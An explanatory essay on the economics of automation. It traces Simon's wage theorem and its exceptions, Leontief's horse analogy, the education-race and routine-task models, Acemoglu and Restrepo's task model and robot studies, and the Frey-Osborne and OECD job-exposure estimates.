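The proof that Herbert Simon cited against Robert Heilbroner in 1966 came from his 1965 book *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management*. Simon was a founder of artificial intelligence research and later won the Nobel prize in economics, but economists forgot the proof. Caselli and Manning (2019), in *Robot arithmetic*, proved a more general version without knowing of his. The economist Joshua Gans pointed out Simon's earlier proof on the blog Digitopoly.

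Simon began with the horses that machines had replaced. When demand for horses fell, their number soon fell too. The number of workers does not shrink in this way when demand for labour falls, so Simon treated labour as the one input in fixed supply and worked out how technical progress would affect wages.

### The proof

Suppose an economy produces only corn, and land is so plentiful that it is free. People can eat the corn or use it as capital, in the form of seed and fodder. Growing one sack takes *a* days of work and *b* sacks of capital, which the farmer must repay with interest at the rate *r*. Competition keeps the price of a sack down to its cost, so if *w* is a day's wage in sacks,

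*wa + (1 + r)b = 1*

Farmers adopt a new method, with inputs *a′* and *b′*, only if it is cheaper at the current wage and interest rate:

*wa′ + (1 + r)b′ < 1*

Farmers who adopt the new technology make a profit, so they and their rivals try to grow more. Everyone who wants a job already has one, so farmers have to outbid each other for workers, and the wage rises until the profit is gone.

If interest does not change, the wage cannot end up lower than it started, because farmers can still use the old method. At a lower wage, any farmer could profit by hiring people to work in the old way, and competition for workers would push the wage back up.

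For example, suppose producing 100 sacks takes 56 days of work and 40 sacks of capital, and interest is 10 per cent. Capital with interest costs 44 sacks, which leaves 56 for the workers, or one sack a day. A new method needs only 28 days of work but 60 sacks of capital. At the old wage it costs 94 sacks, 66 for capital and 28 for labour, so farmers adopt it. Once competition has removed the profit, workers receive the 34 sacks left after paying for capital, or 1.21 sacks a day. Wages have risen by 21 per cent even though the new method halves the work needed per sack. But the labour share, the fraction of national income paid to workers, has fallen from 93 to 85 per cent, where income is the harvest minus the capital used up.

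Simon concluded that if interest stays constant, "an advance in technology can only produce a rising level of real wages". Caselli and Manning reach the same conclusion for any technology that has constant returns to scale. With a single good, total wages are output minus the cost of capital:

*wL = F(L, K, θ) − (r + δ)K*

Here *L* is labour, *K* is capital, *θ* is the state of technology and *δ* is the rate at which capital wears out. Better technology raises *F* directly. It may also lead firms to use more capital, but the last unit of capital adds exactly what it costs, so a small change in *K* does not change what is left for workers. Workers therefore receive the whole direct gain.

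Both proofs assume that everyone finds work at some wage, so neither can show that automation will not cause unemployment.

### When capital is scarce

In the corn example, the new method needs three times as much capital per worker. If the capital stock cannot grow immediately, farmers bid against each other for the existing capital and the interest rate rises to 25 per cent, where the two methods cost the same. The table shows what happens to a workforce that supplies 56 days of work.

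| | Before the invention | After it, with the same capital | After capital has tripled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital (sacks) | 40 | 40 | 120 |
| Interest rate | 10% | 25% | 10% |
| Harvest (sacks) | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Paid to owners of capital | 44 | 50 | 132 |
| Paid to workers | 56 | 50 | 68 |
| Daily wage (sacks) | 1.00 | 0.89 | 1.21 |

At first the invention lowers wages by 11 per cent and adds nothing to the harvest, because there is not enough capital to use it. While both methods are in use, the wage stays at 0.89. If capital per worker grew by 5 per cent a year, this period would last more than twenty years. A real economy has many methods to choose from, so wages would recover more gradually.

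Simon acknowledged this exception, writing that technical progress could lower wages only by increasing the need for capital so much that interest rates rose sharply. Caselli and Manning see no particular reason for new technology to keep interest rates high in the long run, but their analysis leaves out the transition. The economist Ben Moll, commenting on Gans's post, said that he, Lukasz Rachel and Pascual Restrepo could overturn the result by assuming that the supply of capital responds less than perfectly to the interest rate.

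### Other ways to reverse the result

The old method protects workers only if its costs other than wages have not risen. Scarce land can undo that protection, just as scarce capital can. Suppose land is limited and a robot that does one person's work costs 100 sacks a year to rent. No farmer will then pay a person more than 100 sacks. If a better robot does the work of two people for the same rent, the wage falls to 50. Farmers can't profit by going back to human labour, because the robots have raised land rents. The gain goes to landowners, as in Ricardo's theory. Caselli and Manning give the modern example of a rare earth needed to build robots.

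Lasting profits can prevent workers from gaining but are less likely to leave them worse off. In the corn example, a company with a patent on the new method could charge farmers 6 sacks per 100 to use it, and wages would stay at one sack a day. It could not push wages lower, because farmers would return to the old method. For wages to fall, the invention would also have to weaken competition among firms that use the old method, for instance by letting a few large companies drive out smaller ones. Caselli and Manning show that the result still holds with a constant mark-up over costs, but a rising mark-up can reverse it.

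With several kinds of worker, the proof guarantees only that at least one kind gains. Suppose pay falls from 100 to 90 for 90 workers and rises from 100 to 250 for the other ten. Average pay rises to 106, but nine in ten workers are worse off. Caselli and Manning accept that most workers can lose, and that the wage of some groups can fall to zero.

Even the average wage can fall if capital goods become more expensive relative to consumer goods. Caselli and Manning prove this with an economy in which one group of workers makes consumer goods, another builds machines, and neither can do the other's job. Suppose, for example, that the builders use no machines, a tenth of the machines wear out each year, and owners require a 5 per cent return. A new technique raises the output of consumer goods by 4 per cent but doubles the amount an extra machine adds to that output. The builders can't make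 machines any faster, so the price of a machine doubles.

| Yearly income, in consumer goods | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Workers making consumer goods | 70 | 44 |
| Workers building machines | 20 | 40 |
| All workers | 90 | 84 |
| Owners of machines | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 100 | 104 |

The loss depends on both the price of machines and the barrier between the two jobs. If workers can move freely between occupations, pay differs only to compensate for training or unpleasant conditions, so all wages rise or fall together and everyone gains. According to Caselli and Manning, most data show that investment goods have become cheaper relative to consumer goods, so this condition for a rising average wage seems to have held in practice.

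Free movement is harder to judge. Manning's 2018 lecture slides, *The Labour Market Impact of New Technology*, compare American occupations between 1980 and 2012. Employment shifted enormously, but relative pay changed little. On the larger of two estimates, an occupation whose employment grew by 10 per cent more than another's had wages only about half a per cent higher. But the occupations a person can choose from often depend on education. The MIT Work of the Future Task Force (2020) reported that since 1980 real wages have risen for American college graduates and fallen for workers with a high-school degree or less. The less educated workers can't have been free to move into the better-paid work.

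### Simon's income projections

In a letter to The New York Review of Books in May 1966, Simon projected an average income of $14,000 in 1986 and $28,000 in 2006. The average in 1966 was $8,395, according to FRED's *Mean Family Income in the United States*, so reaching $28,000 required growth of 3 per cent a year for forty years. The table converts official family incomes to 1966 dollars using the ordinary consumer price index.

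| | Simon's projection | Average family income | Median family income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1966 | | $8,400 | $7,500 |
| 1986 | $14,000 | $10,300 | $8,700 |
| 2006 | $28,000 | $12,400 | $9,400 |

The average family in 2006 had less than half the income Simon projected, and the median family had a third. The U.S. Census Bureau put the median at $58,407 in 2006 dollars. Newer price indexes, which show less past inflation, raise the 2006 average to about $14,000, the figure Simon expected twenty years earlier. Family income also grew because many more wives took paid jobs, so it overstates the growth of wages.

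The projection failed mainly because Simon used too high a growth rate. His theorem gives only the direction in which wages move, not the rate, and average income did rise. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, American productivity grew by 2.8 per cent a year from 1947 to 1973 and much more slowly afterwards, except between 2000 and 2007. An economist in 1965 had little reason to expect the slowdown.

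The gap between the average and the median has a different cause. The MIT Task Force describes a "Great Divergence" in which typical workers' pay lagged behind productivity. This is consistent with the theorem, which allows both a falling labour share and widening inequality. But a voter who took "automation raises wages" to mean that typical pay would keep up with productivity would have been misled.

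### Heilbroner's ceiling on demand

Heilbroner's March 1966 review of the book accepted Simon's growth rate but objected to where it led. Daniel Akst, in *Automation Anxiety*, quotes his calculation that average family income would reach $56,000 by 2025 and $112,000 by 2045. Heilbroner thought people would run out of things to buy long before then, unless the economy became "a collective vomitorium".

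Simon replied that people, given a little warning, could find reasonable ways to spend $112,000 without vomiting. He also pointed out that unemployment was below 4 per cent after half a century of rapid technical advance, although the tax cut of 1964 and the Vietnam War had helped lower it. In *The Automation Bogy*, published in Dissent, he mocked the idea of a future in which jobless people have no money for food yet must eat until they vomit.

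That joke points to a real gap in the glut story, but Heilbroner had a second argument. In his reply to Simon's letter, he said workers displaced from farms and factories had moved into services because people wanted more services and services had been slow to mechanize. He expected technology to displace labour there just as effectively, leaving public jobs and shorter hours as the main remedies. He did not expect consumption to reach a ceiling for another 50 to 75 years, or between 2016 and 2041.

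Heilbroner's ceiling on demand remains untested, because his $56,000 is roughly half a million dollars in today's prices and average family income has never come close to that. At the incomes families did reach, they kept finding things to buy, as they had after Keynes forecast a fifteen-hour week. Heilbroner's argument about services does not depend on the ceiling. In Simon's model, it makes no difference which jobs machines take as long as human labour remains scarce, and Heilbroner was in effect asking what happens when it is no longer scarce.

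### Leontief's horses

Wassily Leontief, who won the Nobel prize in economics in 1973, thought that machines might replace workers as they had replaced horses. In *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?* (1979), he warned against reading high productivity as a sign that workers were safe. If tractors gradually replace horses and the harvest stays the same, productivity, usually measured as the harvest per horse, rises until the last horse is gone.

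Leontief argued that shorter hours had absorbed technological unemployment in the past. The average week in American manufacturing fell from 67 hours in 1870 to 42 in the mid-1940s, but it was still 41.8 in 1977. Because hours had stopped falling, he expected unemployment to become involuntary. He thought investment would help little because each new job needed more capital than the last. One new copper smelter, for example, had cost $450 million and employed fewer than fifty men per shift. He proposed a shorter working week, with income policies to maintain family incomes, and opposed any attempt to slow automation.

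By 1983 he was making the comparison more bluntly. In a newsletter article quoted in Conversable Economist's *Automation and Job Loss* (2016), he wrote that a farmer could not keep his horses by feeding them fewer oats, and called it "a simple fact" that the economy would need fewer people. He added that horses caused no political problem because they don't vote.

His remark about oats identifies a gap in the wage theorem. Caselli and Manning assume people will work for any wage above zero, but a horse that earns less than the cost of its feed is not worth keeping. The theorem guarantees that some kind of worker gains, but it allows the pay of another kind to fall below the cost of living. Horses were also easy to replace for a long time without disappearing. *Learning (more) from horse employment history* describes how new tasks kept arising for them even after railways took over some of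 their work. Their employment collapsed in the first half of the twentieth century, once the internal combustion engine became a general substitute.

Leontief's employment forecast did badly. American unemployment was above 10 per cent when he wrote in the autumn of 1982, but it fell to 5.5 per cent or less in several later periods, including the late 1980s and the mid-1990s. His forecast about income did better. He had asked who would benefit from the machines, and as Conversable Economist notes, inequality rose and low-skilled workers lost opportunities.

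Leontief's detailed projections were milder than his metaphor. Leontief and Duchin (1986), in *The Future Impact of Automation on Workers*, used input-output analysis, which records what each industry buys from every other and how much labour it needs per unit of output. An economist can change those requirements to reflect new machines, then add up the jobs needed to produce a given set of goods. Leontief and Duchin concluded that automation would not cause dramatic unemployment by 2000 if the transition went smoothly. Unemployment in 2000 was about 4 per cent, so the projection was right, though if unemployment had been high, they could have blamed a rough transition. Their method counts jobs without letting wages adjust, unlike Simon's proof, which assumes full employment and lets wages change.

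### Simon's other forecast

Simon also predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. AGIRecord's *Herbert A. Simon* traces the prediction to the 1965 book and The American Interest's *Lessons from the First Automation Crisis* (2020) dates it to 1956, but it was badly wrong in either case.

If it had come true, the assumption that labour is the one input nobody can manufacture would have been false. Caselli and Manning consider the case of robots identical to people and find that, under perfect competition, wages and the prices of all goods would fall to zero in the long run, in an economy of total abundance. They add that the economy could not reach this state instantly and that their model cannot describe the transition. If land or some mineral stayed scarce, its owners would collect the gains, as in the example of the rented robots.

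Simon was more cautious in a 1960 essay about the company of 1985. He wrote that people kept their greatest advantage over machines in flexible problem-solving, using their senses and hands, and walking over rough ground to wherever they were needed. In *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*, Langlois (2002) found that the essay's predictions had held up remarkably well.

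## Models of which workers machines replace

Simon proved that at least one kind of worker gains from a new machine, but his proof does not identify which kind. Since the 1970s, economists have built three main models to answer that question, each prompted by facts that the previous one could not explain.

### The race between education and technology

In 1974 the Dutch economist Jan Tinbergen compared the labour market to a race. Technology raises the demand for educated workers, schools and colleges raise the supply, and graduates' pay depends on which moves faster. Katz and Murphy (1992), in *Changes in Relative Wages, 1963-1987*, used a model of this kind to explain why the pay of American college graduates, relative to that of high-school graduates, fell in the 1970s and then rose in the 1980s, a pattern that a steady advance of technology could not produce by itself. Among workers with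 up to five years' experience, college graduates earned 1.61 times as much as high-school graduates in 1969, 1.44 times in 1979 and 1.82 times in 1987.

Their model has two kinds of labour, college (*H*) and high-school (*L*), with wages *w_H* and *w_L*:

*ln(w_H/w_L) = (1/σ) × [D − ln(H/L)]*

Here *σ* is the elasticity of substitution between the two kinds of labour, and *D* is the relative demand for college labour. Nobody can observe *D* directly, so Katz and Murphy assumed that it rises in a straight line. From 25 years of survey data on about 1.4 million workers, they estimated

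*ln(w_H/w_L) = −0.709 × ln(H/L) + 0.033 × year + constant*

The trend raises the wage ratio by 3.3 per cent a year, and each one per cent rise in the relative supply of graduates lowers it by 0.7 per cent. The ratio therefore stays level if relative supply grows by about 4.7 per cent a year. In the 1970s supply grew faster than its average, and in the 1980s it grew more slowly, which explains the ratio's dip and recovery without any change in the pace of technology.

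The equation accounts for about half of the variation in the ratio. Katz and Murphy called the fit tolerable, except from the late 1970s to the early 1980s. They were wary of estimating the elasticity from 25 yearly observations that were not independent of each other, and showed that other values also fitted the data but implied a different history of demand. If *σ* is 1 or less, demand for graduates grew fairly steadily, but at higher values it slowed in the 1970s and surged in the 1980s. The data were therefore consistent with the assumption that demand grew in a straight line, but did not establish it.

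Autor (2017), in *Discussion of “Recent Flattening in the Higher Education Wage Premium”*, tested the line on later years. Using data up to 1992, he got almost the same estimates as Katz and Murphy, a trend of 2.8 per cent a year and a supply effect of 0.63. Relative supply then grew by about 1.8 per cent a year until 2004 and 2.6 per cent a year from then until 2012, so the formula implies that the ratio should have risen by about 1.7 per cent a year and then 1.2 per cent. Autor's exact projection for the twenty years was a rise of 30.4 log points, or about 36 per cent. The actual rise was 11.6 log points, or about 12 per cent.

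When he fitted the equation to the whole period from 1963 to 2012, it accounted for 94 per cent of the variation, but the estimated elasticity of substitution rose from 1.4 to 3.3. A government that raised the relative supply of graduates by 10 per cent would cut the wage ratio by about 6.5 per cent on the 1992 estimate, but by only about 3 per cent on the later one.

The supply half of the model has held up better than the demand half. In *The Race between Education and Technology*, which covers 1890 to 2005, Goldin and Katz gave the spread of high schools from around 1910 a key role in narrowing pay gaps up to 1980. They attributed much of the widening since then to slower growth in the number of college workers. The supply of graduates began growing faster after 2004, and the wage ratio rose by only 1.65 log points over the next eight years. Autor calculated that it would have risen by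 5.47 log points if supply growth had not sped up.

Demand growth fell by about a third after 1992, from 2.8 to 1.84 log points a year, while firms were investing heavily in computers. Economists fixed the equation by allowing the slope of the trend to change. Autor pointed out that they did this to fit the data, and that nothing in the theory had suggested it.

Another weakness of the model, present from the start, is that technology only makes one or both groups of workers more productive, as Acemoglu and Autor (2011) note in *Skills, Tasks and Technologies*. At the estimated elasticities, better tools for graduates also raise everyone else's wages. Yet Katz and Murphy's own figures show that real weekly pay for full-time workers with 12 years of schooling fell by about 4 per cent between 1979 and 1987, and by 18 per cent for young men with the same schooling. Technology cannot explain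 those losses in the model because machines never take over anyone's work.

### The rule about routine tasks

Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003), in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, replaced the unexplained trend with an account of what computers do. They argued that computers follow instructions just as the Jacquard loom of 1801 did when it wove patterns from punched cards. They called a task routine if a machine can do it by following explicit programmed rules, as with bookkeeping or moving a windscreen into place on an assembly line. Other tasks are hard to automate because, as the philosopher Michael Polanyi had observed, people can do them without being able to explain how.

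In their formal model, output depends on routine and nonroutine work. Computers can replace people perfectly in routine work, so nobody can earn more for it than a computer costs. Suppose each kind of work accounts for half of all costs and a day of either pays $100. If the price of a computer that does a day's routine work falls to $50, so does the routine wage. Firms then use much more routine work, which makes nonroutine work more valuable, and in this example its wage doubles to $200.

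Workers can switch between clerical and nonroutine work, but not all of them are equally good at both. A clerk who is half as productive at nonroutine work as at clerical work switches and still earns $100. One who is a third as productive also switches, but earns $67. Unlike the education race model, this model allows technology to reduce some people's pay.

To test the model, Autor and his coauthors combined government descriptions of the tasks in each occupation with census and survey data from 1960 to 1998. Routine work declined from the 1970s, while analytical and interpersonal work grew. These shifts were concentrated in the industries that computerised fastest and appeared at every level of education. In the 1960s, before most firms had computers, the shifts were small and statistically insignificant, so an older trend is less likely to explain the later ones.

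Autor and colleagues estimated that these changes explain 60 per cent of the shift in demand towards college graduates between 1970 and 1998. An earlier draft, *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (Autor, Levy and Murnane, 2001), had put the share at 30 to 40 per cent, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

The rule also implied that middle-paid work would shrink. Clerks and assembly workers generally earned more than cleaners and less than managers, and their jobs had the most routine tasks. Economists call this hollowing out of the middle "polarisation". It began to appear in American employment during the 1990s, and Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020), in *Robots and Jobs*, cite growing evidence that the automation of low- and medium-skill occupations has contributed to it.

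### Where the rule broke down

The critical assumption was that a machine needs explicit instructions. The 2003 article gave truck driving as an example of work that computers had little prospect of replacing or helping, and legal writing and medical diagnosis as examples of work where computers would make people more valuable. It also classed driving through city traffic and reading the handwriting on a cheque as tasks that programmed rules could not handle.

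Machines have since learned to do much of this work without anyone writing down the rules. Neural networks, programs that adjust themselves to fit examples, were already reading several million cheques a day in the late 1990s. Driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in several American cities, and self-driving trucks have begun to haul freight in Texas. Language models, which learn from huge collections of text, draft legal documents, write computer code and make arguments.

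Autor and his coauthors limited their claim to the technology of the time. They wrote that creative and problem-solving tasks "do not (yet) lend themselves to computerization", and they mentioned neural networks in a footnote as a technology under development. The rule described the period from 1970 to 1998 well, and its boundary held for most jobs for years afterwards. But a student in 2003 could not have used it to tell which skills would be safe for a forty-year career, because a machine may be able to learn a task that nobody can describe.

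The failure of the boundary between human and machine tasks does not refute the rest of the model. If machines can write a contract for $50, the model still implies that nobody will earn much more than that for writing an equally good one. But economists can no longer use it to predict which tasks machines will take.

### Productivity, displacement and reinstatement

The third model treats the boundary between people and machines as something that moves. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, line up the tasks needed for production from *N − 1* to *N*. Machines do the tasks up to a point *I*, and people do the rest. In the simplest version, the labour share is *N − I*. Automation raises *I* and so reduces the labour share, while the invention of new tasks for people raises *N* and increases it. Total wages are output multiplied by the labour share, so there are three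 effects to add up:

- The productivity effect raises output, because firms use a cheaper way of doing the work, and with it the demand for labour in the remaining tasks.
- The displacement effect reduces the labour share as machines take over tasks.
- The reinstatement effect raises the labour share when new tasks arise for people.

Suppose production needs ten tasks, and output is the tenth root of the ten quantities multiplied together. Each task then receives a tenth of national income, whether workers or machines do it. Sixty workers do six of the tasks, ten to a task, and 60 machines do the other four, 15 to a task. An invention now lets machines do one of the workers' tasks, so workers and machines do five tasks each, with 12 workers or 12 machines to a task. The table compares machines that each do the work of one person with machines that each do the work of ten, setting output before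 the invention at 100 in both cases.

| | Before the invention | After, if a machine does the work of one person | After, if a machine does the work of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 102 | 128 |
| Labour share | 60% | 50% | 50% |
| Total wages | 60 | 51 | 64 |

The displacement effect is the same in both cases, but demand for labour falls by 15 per cent in one and rises by 7 per cent in the other. Workers gain only if output rises by more than a fifth, which requires each machine to do the work of about five people. Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore worry less about brilliant machines than about "so-so technologies", which are just good enough to replace people but add little to output. They give automated customer service as an example.

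If a new task for people then replaces one of the machines' tasks, the labour share returns to 60 per cent. Even if output stays at 102, total wages rise from 51 to 61, which is slightly more than before the invention.

The fall in wages from 60 to 51 is consistent with Simon's proof, which allowed for an exception when the rent of machines rises. It rises here because the example fixes the number of machines at 60. If investors kept building machines until the rent returned to its original level, there would be about 98 of them, and total wages would end up 8 per cent higher than at the start, even though each machine does the work of only one person. In their robot study, however, Acemoglu and Restrepo assumed that robots become more expensive as firms in an area buy more of them. They thought this reasonable in the medium term because about two-thirds of the cost of a robot goes to local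 specialists who install, program and maintain it.

In models with several kinds of worker, automation hurts some groups more than others. Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo (2024), in *Tasks At Work*, give each skill group its own strengths across tasks. Restrepo (2023), in his review *Automation*, stresses that automation reduces opportunities for the workers it displaces, while its productivity effect comes from lower costs. The model can therefore explain why pay fell for some groups while output grew, which the model of a race between education and technology could not.

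### What the model finds in American history

Acemoglu and Restrepo used the model to explain changes in total American wages per person. For each industry, they calculated how much changes in the cost of labour and capital should have moved the labour share, and attributed the rest of the change to shifts in how tasks were divided between workers and machines. They counted unexplained falls in the labour share as displacement and unexplained rises as reinstatement. The table gives the main effects, in per cent a year. Shifts between industries and changes in relative costs make up the small remainder.

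| | 1947–1987 | 1987–2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of total wages per head | 2.5 | 1.33 |
| Productivity effect | +2.4 | +1.54 |
| Displacement effect | −0.48 | −0.70 |
| Reinstatement effect | +0.47 | +0.35 |

Displacement and reinstatement cancelled out for forty years after the war. After 1987 displacement sped up and reinstatement slowed, and the two changes together reduced labour demand by about 10 per cent over thirty years. But the largest cause of slower wage growth was slower productivity growth. *A Task-Based Approach to Inequality* (2024) links this faster automation to rising demand for skilled workers.

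These estimates measure automation indirectly, as whatever the other terms leave unexplained, so Acemoglu and Restrepo checked them against direct evidence. Industries with more robots, or with more routine jobs in 1990, showed larger shifts away from labour, and industries with more new job titles showed shifts towards it. Moving work abroad also shifted tasks away from American workers, but it affected different industries and did not weaken the link between automation and the shifts away from labour.

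The model also fits an older episode. Between about 1850 and 1870, as horse-drawn reapers and harvesters spread, the labour share in American farming fell from 33 to 17 per cent. Demand for labour still grew across the economy because production moved to industry, where the labour share was higher. The industrial labour share also rose, from 47 per cent in 1850 to 55 per cent by 1890. Acemoglu and Restrepo interpret that rise as the result of new kinds of factory and office work. They found no comparable effect from new tasks after 1987.

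### Robots in the United States and Germany

Studies of robots measure automation directly. An industrial robot works without a human operator, and firms can reprogram it for several manual jobs, such as welding and painting. In *Robots and Jobs*, Acemoglu and Restrepo compared 722 American commuting zones, the areas within which people live and travel to work. They scored each zone's exposure to robots from its mix of 19 industries and the spread of robots in each. A zone with a tenth of its workers in an industry that added ten robots per thousand workers would score one.

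Acemoglu and Restrepo predicted each zone's exposure to robots from its industries in 1970 and from the spread of robots in five European countries that were ahead of the United States. Comparing the zones that bought the most robots with the rest would have been misleading, because a car maker may install robots when its unions have pushed up wages, or put off buying them because of a local recession, and either event could change employment by itself.

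Acemoglu and Restrepo's "Robots and Jobs" (2020) found that one more robot per thousand workers reduced a US commuting zone's employment rate by 0.39 percentage points and its wages by 0.77 per cent, compared with a zone that had no exposure. Robots in one zone also make goods cheaper elsewhere. Allowing for such benefits, the paper estimated that one more robot per thousand workers reduced the national employment rate by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42 per cent, or about 3.3 fewer workers employed per robot. The national figures are less certain than the local ones because they depend on a model of how the zones trade with each other.

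The United States added about one robot per thousand workers between 1993 and 2007. With a workforce of roughly 130 million, that implies a loss of a little over 400,000 jobs, which is significant for the places concerned but small for the country.

Several checks support the local result. The most exposed zones had shown no unusual trends between 1970 and 1990, and the effect did not depend on the car industry, which used 38 per cent of the robots. Other machinery and computers had no negative effect on jobs or wages. That matches the model, in which better tools for existing tasks help workers and only machines that take over tasks can harm them.

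Robots had milder effects in Germany, even though Germany had many more of them per worker. Wolfgang Dauth and his colleagues found that robots reduced employment in German manufacturing, but that growth in services made up for the loss. Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute the contrast to Germany's ageing workforce. Where middle-aged production workers are scarce and expensive, replacing them saves more money, so the productivity effect is larger. Japan and South Korea, which are also ageing fast, seem to fit the same pattern.

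That explanation is plausible but hard to separate from others. Germany exports more than six times as much robot equipment per worker as the United States, so it also gains jobs from making the machines. Its unions and works councils may matter too. Still, the comparison confirms the model's prediction that the same technology can affect employment differently in different labour markets.

### New kinds of work

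Reinstatement is harder to study than robots because nobody counts new tasks. The economist Jeffrey Lin measured some of them by comparing successive editions of official lists of job titles. Using his data, Acemoglu and Restrepo calculated that about half of American employment growth between 1980 and 2015 was in occupations whose titles or tasks had changed. Some were new jobs in app development, database design or computer security. Others, such as administrative assistants and medical equipment technicians, took on more specialised work within an older occupation.

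This is good evidence that new work matters, but it probably overstates how much new tasks added to employment. If an occupation gains one new title and then hires a thousand people, many of them may be doing the old tasks. The clerical and service work that replaced American telephone operators' jobs is a firmer example, though only some of it was new.

The model does not predict how fast new tasks will arise. The version that Acemoglu and Restrepo applied to American history takes *N* as given. They offer two reasons why *N* might have grown more slowly after 1987. Automation may have become technically easier relative to inventing new work, or firms may have had stronger incentives to automate. They find the second more plausible, citing tax rules that favour equipment over workers, the business models of large technology companies and declining government support for long-term research.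 But they present these explanations as ideas to investigate and say they do not have complete answers.

This gap limits the model's use in forecasting. In the example of ten tasks, anyone forecasting wages has to guess whether a new task will replace one that machines have taken. Anyone who counts the jobs exposed to AI, or uses a task model to estimate how much AI will add to output, has to make the same guess. The two effects balanced in the postwar decades, but they may not balance again.

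### Bargaining power and policy

Some economists think all three models blame technology for the effects of political decisions. Josh Bivens and Ben Zipperer attribute slow wage growth mainly to the decline of unions, the erosion of the federal minimum wage and other policies that favoured employers (*Unbalanced labor market power is what makes technology—including AI—threatening to workers*, Economic Policy Institute, 2024). They regard technology as a distraction from these causes, and argue that the best way to protect workers from AI is to strengthen their bargaining position.

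The argument dates back to at least 1992, when Katz and Murphy listed the decline of unions and the falling real value of the minimum wage as rival explanations. Goldin and Katz also found that institutions had affected pay gaps at several points, especially in the 1940s and the late 1970s. The slowdown in demand for graduates after 1992 also supports the critics, because a theory that attributes the trend to computers should have held during a computer boom.

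The critics' objection is most serious for the estimates of displacement. If employers in an industry merged and gained the power to pay workers less than they add to output, the labour share would fall, and the calculation would count the fall as automation even if no firm had bought a machine. Acemoglu and Restrepo accept that employers' power over wages and rising mark-ups on the goods firms sell could both distort their estimates. Ordinary union bargaining would not distort them, provided that firms still choose how many people to employ at the agreed wage.

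The results of their robot study are harder to explain by policy, because it compares areas of the same country under the same federal minimum wage and labour law. The timing also fits robots as the cause, since the exposed areas showed no sign of trouble before robots spread. But the study's estimate, a 0.42 per cent fall in wages for each robot per thousand workers, is far too small to account for decades of slow wage growth. Robots are only one form of automation, so the critics cannot rule out a larger role for technology, but the evidence for one comes mostly from the estimates that employers' power could distort.

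## Forecasts made by counting exposed jobs

Task models explain past changes in pay better than they predict which tasks machines will take over next. Since 2013, researchers have tried to address this weakness by listing the tasks in each job and judging which ones a machine could do. The results measure a job's exposure, meaning how many of its tasks a technology could do, but newspapers and governments have often read them as forecasts of job loss.

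The best-known figure comes from *The Future of Employment* by the Oxford researchers Frey and Osborne (2013), which put 47 per cent of American workers in occupations at high risk of automation. They dropped the older rule that computers can do only routine work, because machines could now learn from examples. They assumed that, with enough data, computers could do almost any task that did not involve one of three "engineering bottlenecks": handling objects in untidy surroundings, thinking creatively and dealing with people.

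### From 70 labels to 47 per cent

Frey and Osborne matched O\*NET, a US government database of the tasks and skills in each occupation, to employment figures for 702 occupations. With a group of machine-learning researchers, they picked 70 occupations they felt sure about and labelled each one 1 if computer-controlled equipment could do all of its tasks, given enough data, and 0 if not.

They then took nine O\*NET scores that reflect the bottlenecks, such as finger dexterity, originality and persuasion, and trained a classifier on the 70 labels. A classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples how to label new ones. This one turns an occupation's nine scores into a single number, *f*, and then into a probability:

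*P = 1/(1 + e^(−f))*

Occupations that resemble those labelled 1 get a high *f*. An *f* of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, and an *f* of 2 gives 0.88. Telemarketers had a probability of 0.99, and writers had 0.04. Frey and Osborne classed occupations with a probability of at least 0.7 as high-risk and added up the people working in them. These occupations made up 47 per cent of employment, while medium-risk occupations made up 19 per cent and low-risk ones 33 per cent.

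The researchers trained the classifier on half of the labelled occupations and tested it on the other half, repeating this a hundred times. Given one occupation labelled automatable and one labelled not automatable, it ranked them correctly about nine times in ten. The labels were therefore consistent with the O\*NET scores, but the test could not show that the labels were correct, because it compared the classifier only with the researchers' own opinions.

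Frey and Osborne gave only a loose timescale, "perhaps a decade or two", and wrote that they made "no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated". Many readers missed these caveats. According to the Khaleej Times' *The AI Revolution Will Change Work. Nobody Agrees How*, one publication ran a headline that robots were about to make half the world's jobs disappear. The New Statesman reported that Olli Kangas, a chief architect of Finland's basic income trial in 2017 and 2018, cited the study.

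### Why the OECD's method gave 9 per cent

Frey and Osborne gave everyone in an occupation the same score. They rated bookkeeping clerks at 98 per cent and retail salespeople at 92 per cent, so all of them counted as high-risk. But *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries* (2016) reported that only 24 per cent of the clerks and 4 per cent of the salespeople did their jobs without group work or face-to-face contact.

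The OECD paper therefore scored individual workers, using a survey of what people did at work. A statistical model estimated how Frey and Osborne's probabilities of automation varied with workers' tasks, education, pay and other characteristics, and then predicted a probability for each person. Only 9 per cent of American workers had a predicted probability of 70 per cent or more.

Much of the difference comes from the cut-off. Suppose an occupation of 100 people scores 0.75, so all 100 count as high-risk. If 30 of them work alone and score 0.96, while the other 70 deal with clients and score 0.66, the average is still 0.75 but only 30 people are above the cut-off. In the OECD estimates, many workers moved from the extremes towards the middle in this way, so the fall from 47 to 9 per cent does not mean that machines could do only a fifth as much work as Frey and Osborne thought.

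The 9 per cent figure is not independent evidence about what machines can do, because the model was trained on Frey and Osborne's probabilities. The estimates still depend heavily on the method. Researchers who applied the 2013 scores to German occupations put 59 per cent of jobs at risk, while the OECD paper put 12 per cent of German workers at high risk. A later OECD estimate was 14 per cent across member countries and 10 per cent for the United States.

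### What both methods leave out

Both methods estimate what machines could do, not whether firms would use them. Firms replace workers when machines are cheaper. Frey and Osborne noted that cotton machinery first spread in Britain because wages there were high relative to the cost of capital. They added that regulation and public resistance could slow adoption. The OECD paper cited a survey in which only 4 per cent of German firms had started, or were about to start, projects under the government's programme for digitising industry.

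Even when firms adopt a machine, jobs can grow if lower prices bring in enough new customers. The Bureau of Labor Statistics gives the example of warehouses, where automation may reduce the staff in each building but also make online shopping cheaper, leading companies to open more warehouses. Displaced workers may also accept lower pay, which gives firms less reason to replace more workers. New tasks can also add jobs, as in the displacement and reinstatement model, but a list of existing tasks cannot include them.

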